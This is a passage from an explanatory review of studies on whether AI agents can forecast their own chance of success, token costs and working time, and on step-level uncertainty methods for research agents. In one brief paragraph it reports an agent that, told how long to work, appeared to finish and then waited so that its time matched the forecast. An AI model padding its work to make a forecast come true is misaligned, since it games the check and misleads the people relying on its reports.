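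Nearly all decisions fitted a simple rule, which was to accept whenever the stated chance of success exceeded some threshold. The threshold could depend on how much the model had earned so far. Barkan and colleagues used the thresholds to work out how much each model valued money. At the threshold p, accepting and declining must be equally attractive, so

$$p\,u(w+1) + (1-p)\,u(w-1) = u(w)$$

Here w is the money earned so far and u(w) is its value to the model. If the threshold is 70% at a balance of zero, losing a dollar counts 2.3 times as much as gaining one. All the models were risk-averse in this sense, so they turned down some contracts that were profitable on average by their own estimates.

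The researchers conclude that the models chose roughly rationally given their forecasts, and lost money because the forecasts were inflated. The consistent thresholds support this. The finding that every model valued more money more highly isn't further evidence, because the equation gives that result for any threshold between 0 and 1. The models stated their forecast and their decision in the same reply, so a model may sometimes have picked a percentage to suit its decision.

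After each accepted contract, the model learned whether its code was correct. Its instructions said that past failures were a sign of overconfidence. By the ninth contract, every model's average estimate of its chance of success was still above 50%, although only half the contracts were within its ability. Buehler's students also stayed optimistic after recalling past deadlines.

Some models nevertheless made better decisions. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts by the fifth one, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed and roughly broke even. Sonnet's forecasts did not get better at separating solvable from unsolvable problems, so it earned more mainly by being choosier. Average profit per contract in dollars is

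$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of solvable accepted}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of unsolvable accepted})$$

Suppose a model accepts 95% of the solvable contracts and 82% of the unsolvable ones, making 6.5 cents per contract. A stricter model that ranks contracts equally well, with an AUROC of about 0.7, might accept 64% of the solvable ones and 36% of the unsolvable ones, and make 14 cents. Lowering every forecast can therefore increase profit when a decision depends on a threshold. A model that ranks contracts no better than chance would accept equal shares of both kinds and earn nothing at any threshold.

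### Why confidence rose in one study and fell in the other

For longer work, Barkan and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent fixes a reported bug in an existing program. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command or editing a file. After every call, they asked the agent to estimate its chance of fixing the bug. They also told it that they were judging the accuracy of its forecasts, not its success at the task.

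All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly in runs that later succeeded, which at first improved the ranking of runs by confidence. It then rose slowly in runs that failed, leaving the ranking worse than at the start. Of ten OpenAI and Claude models and settings, only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than those that didn't.

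In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, the agents' confidence fell during the run, most steeply for Claude, from 58% to 17%. They call this "cold feet". The drop was not a useful sign of failure, because confidence fell by similar amounts in successful and failed runs. Claude's confidence fell more in the runs that succeeded (46 points) than in those that failed (38 points).

Neither pattern is what a calibrated forecaster would produce. Over all runs, including those that have already gone wrong, probability theory requires that

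$$E\big[P(\text{success}\mid\text{history so far})\big] = P(\text{success})$$

The E stands for the average over runs. If 27% of runs succeed, the average forecast should be 27% at every stage, even as forecasts rise for the runs that are going well and fall for the others. Claude's average forecast was ten points too high at 50% of the steps and ten points too low at 75%.

The two studies most likely found opposite trends because they asked agents in different positions. Barkan's forecasts came from the agent doing the work, with its own decisions and earlier forecasts still in the conversation. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that an agent that has committed to an action tends to justify it instead of criticizing it. Kaddour's forecasts came from an outside monitor that was prompted to look for signs of confusion. It was also judging unfinished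 work, which may look like failing work. When Claude saw a finished patch, its average forecast rose from 17% back up to 61%. Similarly, the observers in Buehler's last study predicted later finishing times than the students doing the work did.

The two studies also used different benchmarks and mostly different models, so the agent's position may not be the whole explanation. A better test would ask both the working agent and a monitor during the same runs. *Last Step Matters* (2026) did this for web-search tasks, with GLM-4.7 as the working agent and the newer GLM-5.1 as the monitor. Halfway through, the monitor was better at ranking successful runs above failed ones, with an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.56. At the end, the working agent was better, with 0.93 against 0.81. The better forecaster can therefore change during a run, but AUROC doesn't measure whether average confidence rises or falls.

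### Newer models

Studies of models released since mid-2026 cover only parts of this sequence, and most still find overconfidence. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models for their chance of success before they started command-line tasks. GLM-5.2, a strong open model, was 13 to 15 points too optimistic on two benchmarks. Two small models were 22 to 41 points too optimistic. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

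In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol judge finished runs by agents built on other models. On the harder tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where 73% of runs succeeded, GPT-5.6 Sol had an ECE of 0.20 and an AUROC of 0.57. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, a benchmark of office work where 39% of runs succeeded, its ECE was 0.58, only slightly better than the 0.61 it would have scored by giving every run a 100% chance of success.

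*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), a study mainly about how well agents predict and control their working time, reports one exception. Agents rebuilt existing programs from scratch and then guessed their own scores out of 100 on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 guessed about 20 points too high, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also too optimistic. Claude Opus 5 usually guessed too low, typically by more than ten points. But when rebuilding the programming language PHP, both newer models guessed about 70 and scored 7 and 14.5. A guessed score also isn't a probability of success, so Opus 5 might still be overconfident about finishing a task completely.

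Mathematics provides an extreme case. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list unsolved geometry problems that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. On the 87 that were suitable, it predicted 62% success on average and solved 10%. Because the model chose the problems using its own estimates, some of this gap is due to the optimizer's curse, the same effect that makes the railway with the lowest cost estimate go over budget.

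Although the model's percentages were unreliable, their order was still useful for choosing which problems to try first. The AUROC was 0.71. The model solved four of the 17 problems that it rated at 75% or higher (24%) and five of the other 70 (7%).

### Multiplying confidence in the parts

Neither Kaddour and colleagues nor Barkan and colleagues asked for a probability for each step and multiplied the answers. Their results show a bias about whole tasks, but not where it comes from. A model might overrate every step, estimate the steps fairly but combine the estimates badly, or never consider the steps. To tell these apart, researchers would have to judge whether each step was right, which is hard in programming because a bug can be fixed in many ways. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) gives this as the reason for training an agent to predict only the final outcome.

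King and colleagues multiplied probabilities for parts of the result rather than for steps in the work. In their method, a model lists the conditions that a successful result must meet, such as that the fault is gone and nothing else has broken. It then collects evidence on each condition from the record of the run, gives each a probability, and multiplies them. In one task, an agent had to enrol an employee in health insurance. The model gave the main conditions 93% to 96% each, which multiplied to 71%, and further conditions about data and company policy lowered the forecast to 58%.

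The table shows the results with GPT-5.6 Sol as the assessor. SkillsBench is a set of long tasks for which the agent gets written instructions for special skills.

| Benchmark | Actual success | ECE, asked directly | ECE, multiplied | Average multiplied forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 73% | 0.20 | 0.16 | 59% |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | 39% | 0.58 | 0.24 | 15% |
| SkillsBench | 49% | 0.46 | 0.22 | 40% |

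Multiplication turned forecasts that were much too high into forecasts that were too low, as in Yudkowsky's multiple-stage fallacy. With a smaller model, Qwen-3.8 27B, the multiplied averages were 70%, 39% and 48%, almost exactly right. Because multiplication gave very different averages with the two models, a developer can't assume that it will give accurate forecasts with another.

The method raised GPT-5.6 Sol's AUROCs for ranking the runs from 0.50–0.57 to 0.62–0.67, but it did not consistently improve Qwen's ranking. To isolate the effect of multiplying, King and colleagues averaged Qwen's probabilities for the same conditions instead. On a separate set of office tasks, averaging gave an ECE of 0.51 and an AUROC of 0.71, while multiplying gave an ECE of 0.13 and an AUROC of 0.67. In this comparison, multiplying lowered the forecasts but did not make them better at identifying the failures.

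They also compared the method with a simple rescaling of Qwen's direct forecasts, fitted on other tasks. The rescaling reduced the ECE from 0.49 to 0.16 on the office work and from 0.41 to 0.14 on SkillsBench, close to the 0.13 and 0.11 that multiplication achieved without using any past outcomes. It did not help on SWE-bench Verified. The rescaling can move forecasts towards or away from 50% but never across it, so it can't turn an 80% forecast into 39%. Platt scaling can move forecasts across 50%, so it would have been a tougher comparison.

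The list of conditions does let a person see why a forecast is low. In another office task, an agent tried to give a support case a status that the system rejected. The agent then corrected the mistake and completed the task. The assessor's evidence included the mistake but not the correction, so the assessor gave the condition about company policy a 10% chance. Although two other conditions got 93% and 95%, the forecast for the whole task was 8%. Someone reading the list could have traced the low forecast to the policy condition, found the correction, and accepted the work.

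## Agents asked how many tokens and minutes they will need

An agent that finishes its task can still cost far more than its user expected. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers usually pay by the token. In several studies, agents were asked to predict how many tokens or minutes a task would take. The agents usually guessed too few tokens and too many minutes.

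### A range at every turn

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's attempt at a task. They then showed the same model the record up to each turn, with a summary of what it had used so far, and asked whether it could still finish within its budget. The model had to answer with a range for how much more it would use or with "impossible". Asking during the original run would have used extra tokens and so changed the usage the model was forecasting.

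| Environment | Task | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Push two boxes onto targets in a small grid | 2,500 tokens |
| Search-R1 | Answer a question that takes several searches | 3,500 tokens |
| SWE-bench | Fix a reported bug in an existing program | Tokens, with a limit based on the median run |
| Warehouse | Run an electronics supplier for about five months | Money, weeks and storage space |

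Warehouse has no natural pass mark, so the researchers gave each run a cash target and limits, chosen so that half the runs met them. The five models were GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. All ran with reasoning off or low, so the results may understate what the models can do.

### Scoring a range

For runs that succeed, a range from L to H gets a score that depends on the true remaining cost R:

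$$S = \begin{cases} \max\left(0,\ 1-\dfrac{H-L}{R}\right) & \text{if } L \le R \le H \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a Sokoban run needs another 1,000 tokens.

| Forecast | Score |
|---|---|
| 900 to 1,100 | 0.8 |
| 600 to 1,400 | 0.2 |
| 400 to 1,500 | 0, because the range is wider than the true cost |
| 700 to 950 | 0, because it misses |
| "Impossible" | 0 |

This score doesn't reward a forecaster for giving a range that nearly always contains the answer. If the true token count is equally likely to be anywhere from 500 to 1,500, the full range always contains it but scores only 0.09 on average. The range from 950 to 1,500 averages 0.30, although it misses 45% of the time. The prompt never told the models how often their ranges should contain the true value, so it is hard to judge their calibration from the share that did, which ran from 0% to 50% across models and environments.

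In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the models underestimated how much more they would need more often than they overestimated it. Gemini and Qwen were the most optimistic, and within an environment, weaker models tended to be more optimistic than stronger ones. The scoring rule can't explain the underestimates, because the best range in the example leaves out low values, so all its misses are overestimates.

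Some of this bias may be optimism about success. Lin and colleagues apparently included forecasts from runs that later failed. A model that predicts it is two moves from solving a puzzle will forecast that it needs few more tokens or minutes, but if it is stuck, it will keep going.

### Good agents and good forecasters

Models that did well at a task were not always good at forecasting the resources they would need. On Search-R1, Opus answered 76% of the questions and Sonnet 71%, but Sonnet's predicted ranges contained the actual amount 37% of the time and Opus's only 23%. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between task performance and forecasting skill.

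That figure is uncertain. Warehouse has no success rate, so we can use only the published scores for the other 15 combinations. These give a correlation of about 0.45, whether we measure forecasting by the ranges or by the judgements of feasibility. With so few combinations, the true correlation could be anywhere from slightly below zero to nearly 0.8.

The models were also late to predict failure. In runs that failed, they still rated success feasible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget was used, and this share dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run. But looking only at failed runs makes any forecaster seem too optimistic. If 100 unfinished runs each have a 75% chance of success, the best yes-or-no answer is "feasible" for all of them, including the 25 or so that will fail.

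The SWE-bench results are better evidence that the models were too slow to give up. Each of the five models made 512 forecasts, and none wrongly answered "impossible". But together they answered "impossible" at some point in only 44 of the 125 failed runs, so they probably should have given that answer more often.

### Stopping early

Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if each run had ended the first time the model answered "impossible".

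| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs | Failed runs stopped | False alarms, share of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64% | 124 of 215 | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 123 of 221 | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 101 of 183 | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 140 of 306 | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 62 of 169 | 2.2% |

Stopping early would have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The estimated savings do not include the resources used to ask for a forecast at every turn.

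These totals combine very different environments. Warehouse produced 545 of the 562 false alarms and the largest savings, up to 91%. GPT-5.2 gave 176 false alarms there. Each run had only about ten forecasts, so those alarms must have stopped at least 18 of the 64 runs that would have met their targets. On SWE-bench, the policy saved 7% to 51% of the tokens in failed runs with no false alarms. On Search-R1, it saved almost nothing for most models because the runs were short.

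Whether to stop also depends on what success is worth. If fixing a bug is worth $20 and finishing the run would cost another $1, the agent should continue whenever its chance of success is above 5%. If the fix is worth only $2, the agent should stop whenever the chance is below 50%. A user can make this choice with a trustworthy probability of success, but not with only an answer of "feasible" or "impossible".

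### Training a small model to forecast

Lin and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model with about 7 billion parameters, on an easier, one-box version of Sokoban. They first used supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model from examples with correct answers. For some versions of the model, they then used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers it produces. The test had equal numbers of feasible and impossible cases.

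| Training | Correct on feasibility | Ranges containing the true cost | Median error of the range's midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 10.5% | 66% |
| Examples with ranges of ±10% | 90.3% | 26.3% | 45% |
| Examples with ranges of ±30% | 91.1% | 37.4% | 54% |
| Examples with ranges of ±1,000 tokens | 90.0% | 89.5% | 170% |
| Examples with ranges of ±30%, then reinforcement learning | 90.0% | 46.8% | 28% |

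The jump in feasibility accuracy from 25.5% to about 90% is partly due to format. A model that always answered "impossible" would have been right half the time, so the untrained model must often have given answers that the researchers could not use. They conclude that the model already had the ability and mainly had to learn how to express it.

The model trained on very wide ranges reached 90% coverage, although the paper describes 47% as a limit that training could not get past. However, those ranges were too vague to be useful. The reward in reinforcement learning had the same form as the score above, so it didn't encourage high coverage either. More importantly, reinforcement learning nearly halved the midpoint error, from 54% to 28%, though a typical forecast was still off by more than a quarter.

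Reinforcement learning without the examples failed. In two versions the model learned to answer "impossible" every time, and in a third it gave single numbers instead of ranges. On a new task, the models earned only 17% to 36% as much reward as on the old one. When the researchers trained the same 7B model on SWE-bench, it judged feasibility correctly only 29% of the time, and none of its ranges contained the true value.

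### Why token costs can compound

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found the same optimism in eight models on SWE-bench Verified. Before starting work, each agent could inspect the program and run commands, and then had to divide the job into stages and estimate the tokens for each. All eight models underestimated the total, and the correlation between forecast and actual use was at most 0.39. People's time estimates often rise when they list the parts of a task, but here listing the stages did not remove the bias.

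The error was worst for input tokens, the text that a model reads. An agent normally rereads the whole history of its run at every step. If each of n steps adds g tokens to that history, the total it reads is

$$g + 2g + \dots + ng = \frac{g\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

If each step adds 1,000 tokens and the agent rereads everything so far at every step, a 20-step run reads 210,000 tokens. An agent that expects only 16 steps will forecast 136,000, so underestimating the steps by 20% leads it to underestimate the tokens by 35%. Lin and colleagues counted only new tokens, so rereading can't explain the optimism they found.

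Even a perfect forecaster would often be wrong about a single run. When Bai and colleagues had each model attempt a task four times, the most expensive attempt cost on average about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as much. A range is therefore more useful than a single figure, if it is wide enough.

*TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue et al., 2026) compared agents' own ranges for their usage with those of a statistical model trained on past runs. Both sets of ranges were supposed to contain the actual usage 90% of the time. Before the work began, the agents' ranges did so 53% of the time. The statistical model's did so 82% of the time, largely because they were twice as wide. For forecasts of remaining usage made during a run, the figures were 77% and 91%.

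The statistical model had no advantage when forecasting a single number before a run. Its error was on average 2% larger than the best competing method's, but 28% smaller once the model could update after each step. Like reference class forecasting, it also needed suitable records. On unfamiliar kinds of task, its errors in forecasting how much more a run would need were 47% larger than the agents' own. Once it had data from 20 tasks of the new kind, its errors were 15% smaller than the agents'.

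Ouyang and colleagues then replayed recorded runs and used these forecasts to decide when to stop. This used 21% fewer tokens than a fixed limit while letting the same share of runs reach their recorded end. They didn't check whether those runs had solved their tasks, so the method may not reduce the number of tokens used per solved task.

### Forecasts in minutes

Studies of clock time mostly find the opposite bias. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models how long they would need for each of 68 short tasks, such as writing a poem or fixing a bug, and then timed them. On average, GPT-5's estimates were 7.0 times the actual duration and GPT-4o's were 4.4 times. But the median estimates of two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, were too short, at 0.55 and 0.78 times the actual duration.

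Garikaparthi also gave GPT-5 and GPT-4o six longer tasks that required tools. GPT-5 finished each in about a minute but had estimated 6 to 26 times as long. GPT-4o finished two in about ten seconds but had estimated more than ten times as long. Its other four runs lasted just over ten minutes, probably because of a time limit, and it had underestimated three of those.

*Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, tested coding agents on longer work. On a mixed set of tasks, Claude Fable 5 overestimated its working time by a factor of three and GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of seven, with the largest errors on short tasks. In an earlier test, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 usually guessed that rebuilding an existing program would take them about an hour and a half. Opus took 85 minutes on average, so its guesses looked well calibrated, but GPT-5.5 took only 17.5 minutes, which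 made its similar guesses about four times too long.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko later tested newer agents on 222 tasks.

| Agent | Forecasts that were too long | Average forecast divided by actual time | Typical miss, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | about 3 | 3.8 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 1.4 | 2.9 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63% | 1.3 | 2.6 times |

These forecasts rose almost in proportion to the actual time, so the agents were no longer making the same guess for every task. Fable and Astra had little bias left, but their individual forecasts were still typically wrong by a factor of nearly three. Dividing all of Sol's forecasts by three would remove most of its bias, but a similar adjustment would not help much with Fable's forecasts.

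### Whether agents quote human durations

Garikaparthi suggests that models learn from their training text how long tasks take people, but have no way to learn their own speed. This would explain why, in one experiment, GPT-5's average overestimate fell from 10 times to 5 when it reasoned at greater length. The longer reasoning slowed its work, which brought the actual time closer to an estimate based on human speed.

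Agents don't just repeat how long a task would take a person, though. When *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* asked instead how long a skilled professional would need, Fable and Sol gave estimates three to four times longer than for themselves. Fable estimated that rebuilding one programming tool would take itself 480 minutes and a person 240,000.

The agents may instead start from the time a person would need and reduce it too little. Fable's estimates for people were about four times its estimates for itself, which were about three times the actual time. If its estimates for people were right, Fable worked about 12 times as fast as a person but assumed it was only four times as fast. We can't confirm this without timing people on the same tasks.

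Human durations don't explain why the small open models guessed too low. OLMo3-7B overestimated easy tasks and underestimated hard ones, which would happen if its guesses varied too little. Qwen3-8B underestimated even more when it reasoned before answering, apparently because it didn't account for the time its reasoning took.

There is better evidence that agents lack a clock. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents how long a finished run had taken. With timestamps in the record, Sol's answers were typically off by 7%. Without timestamps, Sol's answers were off by a factor of more than five, and Fable's and Astra's by a factor of about 2.6. An agent that can't tell how long it has just worked has little basis for learning how fast it works.

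An agent with a clock could also make its time forecast come true by adjusting how long it works. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told Astra how long to work, it finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs. But in 14 of the 158 runs whose records they could classify, it appeared to finish and then waited. Anyone checking a time forecast should therefore have the agent work in a separate session where it can't see the forecast, as both studies of coding agents did in their main tests.

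### Too few tokens and too many minutes

An agent can make both errors at once, because its writing time depends on its speed as well as on the amount it writes:

$$\text{minutes} = \frac{\text{tokens written}}{\text{tokens per minute}}$$

An agent that underestimates how fast it writes can overestimate its time even when it underestimates its tokens. Suppose it expects to write 20,000 tokens at 600 a minute, which would take 33 minutes, but actually writes 40,000 at 4,800 a minute. It finishes in just over 8 minutes, a quarter of its forecast, despite writing twice as many tokens as it expected. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* reports that agents do tend to underestimate their writing speed, and that thinking and writing took up more than 80% of the time in its program-rebuilding runs.

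This would reconcile the two sets of results, but none of these studies collected both forecasts from the same agents on the same runs. The studies also used different tasks and mostly different models, which could explain some of the contrast.

Whether agents are optimistic therefore depends on what they are forecasting. They usually overestimate their chance of success and underestimate their token use, which are both optimistic errors, but overestimating their working time is a pessimistic error. A developer who doubled every forecast to correct for optimism might improve the token forecasts, but would make Sol's time forecasts six times too long instead of three.

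## Research agents: can confidence at each step predict the outcome?

The earlier a user stops a run that is going to fail, the more tokens they save. Research agents, which answer hard questions by searching the web and reading pages, can take 80 steps on one question, and each step gives some measure of how sure the model is. Two methods, SAUP and UProp, combine these measures into one figure for the whole run. Both assume that the middle steps carry information about the outcome, but a later study found that they carry very little in search tasks.

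### SAUP: weighting each step by its situation

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Propagation on LLM Agent*, describe SAUP (Situation Awareness Uncertainty Propagation). It starts from the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words at each step. The less likely the words, the higher the step's uncertainty U. SAUP multiplies this by a weight W, which is larger when the run seems to be going off course, and combines the N steps:

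$$U_{\text{run}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W_i U_i)^2}$$

The weights depend on two distances. "Inquiry drift" measures how far the run has moved from the original question, and the "inference gap" measures how far a search result is from the thought that led to it. A statistical model uses both to classify the run as on course, moderately off course or badly off course. In one example, an agent had to find the birthplace of the senator for the first of a state senate's 62 districts. Its searches found nothing useful, so it looked up Barack Obama and answered Honolulu. The agent's wording was confident at every step, and only the distances indicated the mistake.

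SAUP's score can rank runs, but it isn't a probability of success. Three steps, each with an uncertainty of 0.2 and a weight of 1, give a score of 0.2. If the third step has a weight of 3, the score rises to 0.38. But thirty steps, each with an uncertainty of 0.2 and a weight of 1, also score 0.2, although under the product rule they are much more likely to fail than a run of three.

Zhao and colleagues tested SAUP with two Llama 3 models and GPT-4o on three sets of questions. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the nine combinations of model and question set.

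| How the score uses the steps | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Best single-step method in each combination | 0.65 |
| All steps, equal weights | 0.67 |
| All steps, later ones weighted more | 0.69 |
| All steps, weighted by the two distances | 0.73 |
| All steps, weighted by the trained model | 0.74 |

The trained version beat the best single-step method by 0.006 to 0.19. Most of the gain came from the distances. The trained model added only about 0.01, and it requires people to label steps as on or off course. The runs were also short, with about two to seven steps on one set of questions.

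### UProp: what earlier decisions pass on

Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, separate the uncertainty in a decision from the uncertainty it inherits. Suppose a booking agent is equally likely to choose either of two airlines, and each airline has one suitable flight. Once the agent has chosen an airline, it has no doubt about the flight. Before the run, though, the flight was a coin toss, and all of that uncertainty came from the earlier choice. In general,

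$$H(y_t \mid x) = H(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x) + \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} I(y_t; y_i \mid y_{i+1},\dots,y_{t-1},x)$$

Here x is the task and y_t is the decision at step t. H is entropy, which is zero if only one decision is possible and grows as more decisions become equally likely. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains once the earlier decisions are known. Each I is the mutual information between two decisions, which is how much knowing the earlier one reduces uncertainty about the later one. In the airline example, the flight has an entropy of one bit, but no uncertainty about it remains once the earlier decisions are known.

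An exact calculation would have to explore every path the agent might take. UProp instead samples ten complete runs, with ten possible decisions at every step, and follows one of the ten. If the alternatives at a step differ widely from the decision the run followed, later steps inherit more uncertainty. To stop long runs from getting high scores just for being long, UProp divides the total by a correction. If u_t is a step's own uncertainty and e_t is what it inherits, the score for one run is

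$$\frac{\sum_t (u_t+e_t)}{\sum_t (1+e_t/u_t)} = \frac{\sum_t w_t u_t}{\sum_t w_t}, \qquad w_t = 1+\frac{e_t}{u_t}$$

The right-hand side follows because u_t + e_t equals w_t u_t. After the correction, UProp is therefore a weighted average of the steps' own uncertainties, with more weight on steps that inherit more uncertainty. Like SAUP, it produces a ranking, not a probability.

Duan and colleagues tested five models. On tasks in a Linux operating system, UProp had an average AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.75 for a plain average of the steps' entropies. On one of the question sets that SAUP used, the figures were 0.63 and 0.59. These small gains take a lot of computation, since ten runs with ten samples per step require about 1,000 sampled decisions for a ten-step task. UProp also needs finished runs, so it can't be used to stop a failing run early.

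SAUP and UProp did less well on longer tasks. *From Sequence to Structure* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested them on customer service, command-line work and GAIA. With Qwen3.5-27B, SAUP averaged an AUROC of 0.60 and UProp 0.59, compared with 0.57 for the plain probability of the model's text. With Gemma 4 26B, the figures were 0.76, 0.72 and 0.71.

### Confidence halfway and at the end

*Last Step Matters* tested the assumption that SAUP and UProp share, though it did not run either method. Five open-weight models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, each answered 646 questions eight times. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and from BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-zh, which ask for facts that are hard to find online. At every step, the researchers recorded the model's stated confidence and four measures based on the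 probabilities it assigned to its words.

Stated confidence at the last step separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no signal had an AUROC above 0.60, and even after 90% of the steps all were below 0.70. Using the lowest confidence so far raised the halfway AUROC from 0.60 to 0.62. Classifiers that combined five signals never beat stated confidence alone.

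Earlier steps didn't improve the final forecast either. Averaging stated confidence over the whole run gives an AUROC of about 0.71, and taking the lowest value gives 0.69, both well below the last step alone. SAUP may have gained from earlier steps because its models judged their finished answers poorly. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, Llama 3 and GPT-4o assessed their own answers with AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.75. Newer models seem to judge their final answers well enough that earlier steps add less, though the questions were also different.

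Confidence was much too high throughout. It averaged 77% halfway through and 65% at the end, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. The expected calibration error (ECE) at the end was 0.34. Rescaling would improve the final estimates, because they rank the runs well by their chance of success, but it would leave the halfway estimates little more informative than the base rate.

However, the 77% refers to the next step, not the final outcome. The main prompt asked how likely the next search or page visit was to produce useful information, and an agent can reasonably be 77% sure of that while doubting that it will ever find the answer. The researchers also tried two prompts about the final answer, with one model on two of the benchmarks, and confidence was again a weak predictor of the outcome until near the end. But both prompts asked for the chance that the *current path* would lead to the answer.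 If an agent has time to try five independent paths with a 20% chance each, the correct reply is 20%, but its chance of finding the answer is about 67%. None of the three prompts asked for plan-level confidence, which has to include the paths an agent may try later.

A good forecast of the whole plan's outcome was probably possible much earlier, because the questions varied widely in difficulty. On BrowseComp, the researchers grouped questions by how often GLM-4.7 answered them correctly in eight runs. It succeeded in 5% of runs on the hard questions, 50% on the medium ones and 91% on the easy ones. If the three groups were equally large, a forecaster who knew only a question's group would have an AUROC of 0.88 before the first step. That figure is somewhat too high because the groups are based on the same runs. Still, the outcomes were far more predictable than one would conclude from the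 agents' confidence halfway through.

### Why early confidence fails

The researchers attribute this to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. In one run, the agent had to name a man who was headmaster of a school from the 1940s to the 1960s, taught a future Nobel laureate, and became an ambassador in the 1970s.

| Step | Action | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for headmasters who became ambassadors | 70% |
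| 2 | Reword the search | 65% |
| 3 | Switch to headmasters whose students won a Nobel Prize | 60% |
| 4 | Switch again, combining all three clues | 55% |
| 5 | Open the Wikipedia page on Francis L. Bartels | 85% |
| 6 | Check whether his school produced a Nobel laureate | 90% |
| 7 | Confirm the answer | 95% |

The first two figures are for a search that the agent soon dropped. The agent's confidence was lowest just before it found the right man, so a rule that stopped runs when confidence fell below 60% would have ended this one a step too early.

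The researchers counted switches by searching the records for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". A manual check showed that this produced almost no false positives but missed about a quarter of the switches.

| Tasks | Runs with a switch | Average switches per run |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 87% | 8.5 |
| BrowseComp-zh | 70% | 4.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 37% | 1.3 |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 50% | 2.1 |

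Confidence became informative after the last switch. For GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp, the AUROC on hard questions was 0.49 one step before the last switch and 0.74 five steps after it. It rose from 0.54 to 0.82 on medium questions and from 0.57 to 0.77 on easy ones, so difficulty alone can't explain the change. But steps after the last switch are also closer to the end of the run, when the agent has seen more evidence, and that could make its confidence more predictive even if switching did no harm. During a live run, it's also impossible to tell whether the latest switch is the last one.

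The command-line tasks also test whether path switching is the problem. In a web search, an agent can drop a bad idea and lose only the steps it has used. A command may create or change files, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows. If path switching is the problem, early confidence should be more useful in command-line tasks. On 89 TerminalBench tasks it was, with a halfway AUROC of 0.66, 0.72 and 0.78 for three models. But lasting changes don't guarantee a useful signal, as the "cold feet" in the coding study by Kaddour and colleagues showed.

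Path switching explains the results on Humanity's Last Exam less well. Runs there had fewer switches than the command-line runs, yet confidence halfway through was also a weak predictor of the outcome. The switch counts include short runs, while the confidence analysis covers only runs of at least 11 steps, which probably switched more often. Even so, path switching is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

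### Pausing to reflect

Developers have used step-level confidence to intervene during a run and final confidence to decide whether to start again. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a method of the first kind, called AUQ. At every step, the agent states its confidence and its doubts, and both stay in its memory. If confidence is below a threshold, usually 80% or more, the agent pauses before acting and generates three new proposals that address the doubts. Each possible action a then gets a score:

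$$S(a) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3} c_k\,[a_k = a]$$

Here c_k is the confidence in proposal k, and the bracket is 1 if that proposal recommends action a and 0 otherwise. If two proposals agree and the third doesn't, the score can't exceed 0.67, so with a threshold of 0.8 only three matching proposals can pass. If the proposals don't pass, an agent working from a shortened history loads the full record and reflects again.

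AUQ raised success from 64% to 74% in a simulated household and from 29% to 43% in a simulated shop. In the household, it turned failure into success on 14.3% of tasks and success into failure on 3.6%. The paper gives these as shares of the failures and of the successes, but they match the overall gain only as shares of all tasks. Reflection also often raised confidence more in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded, a side effect Zhang and colleagues call "delusional confirmation".

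### Starting again

In *BrowseConf*, Ou, Li and colleagues (2025) let the agent finish and then ask how sure it is of its answer. If its stated confidence is below a threshold, the agent starts again, for up to ten attempts. It returns the first answer that meets the threshold, or the one it rated highest if none does. One version starts afresh each time, another passes on a summary of the previous attempt, and a third, BrowseConf-Neg, tells the agent to find a different answer.

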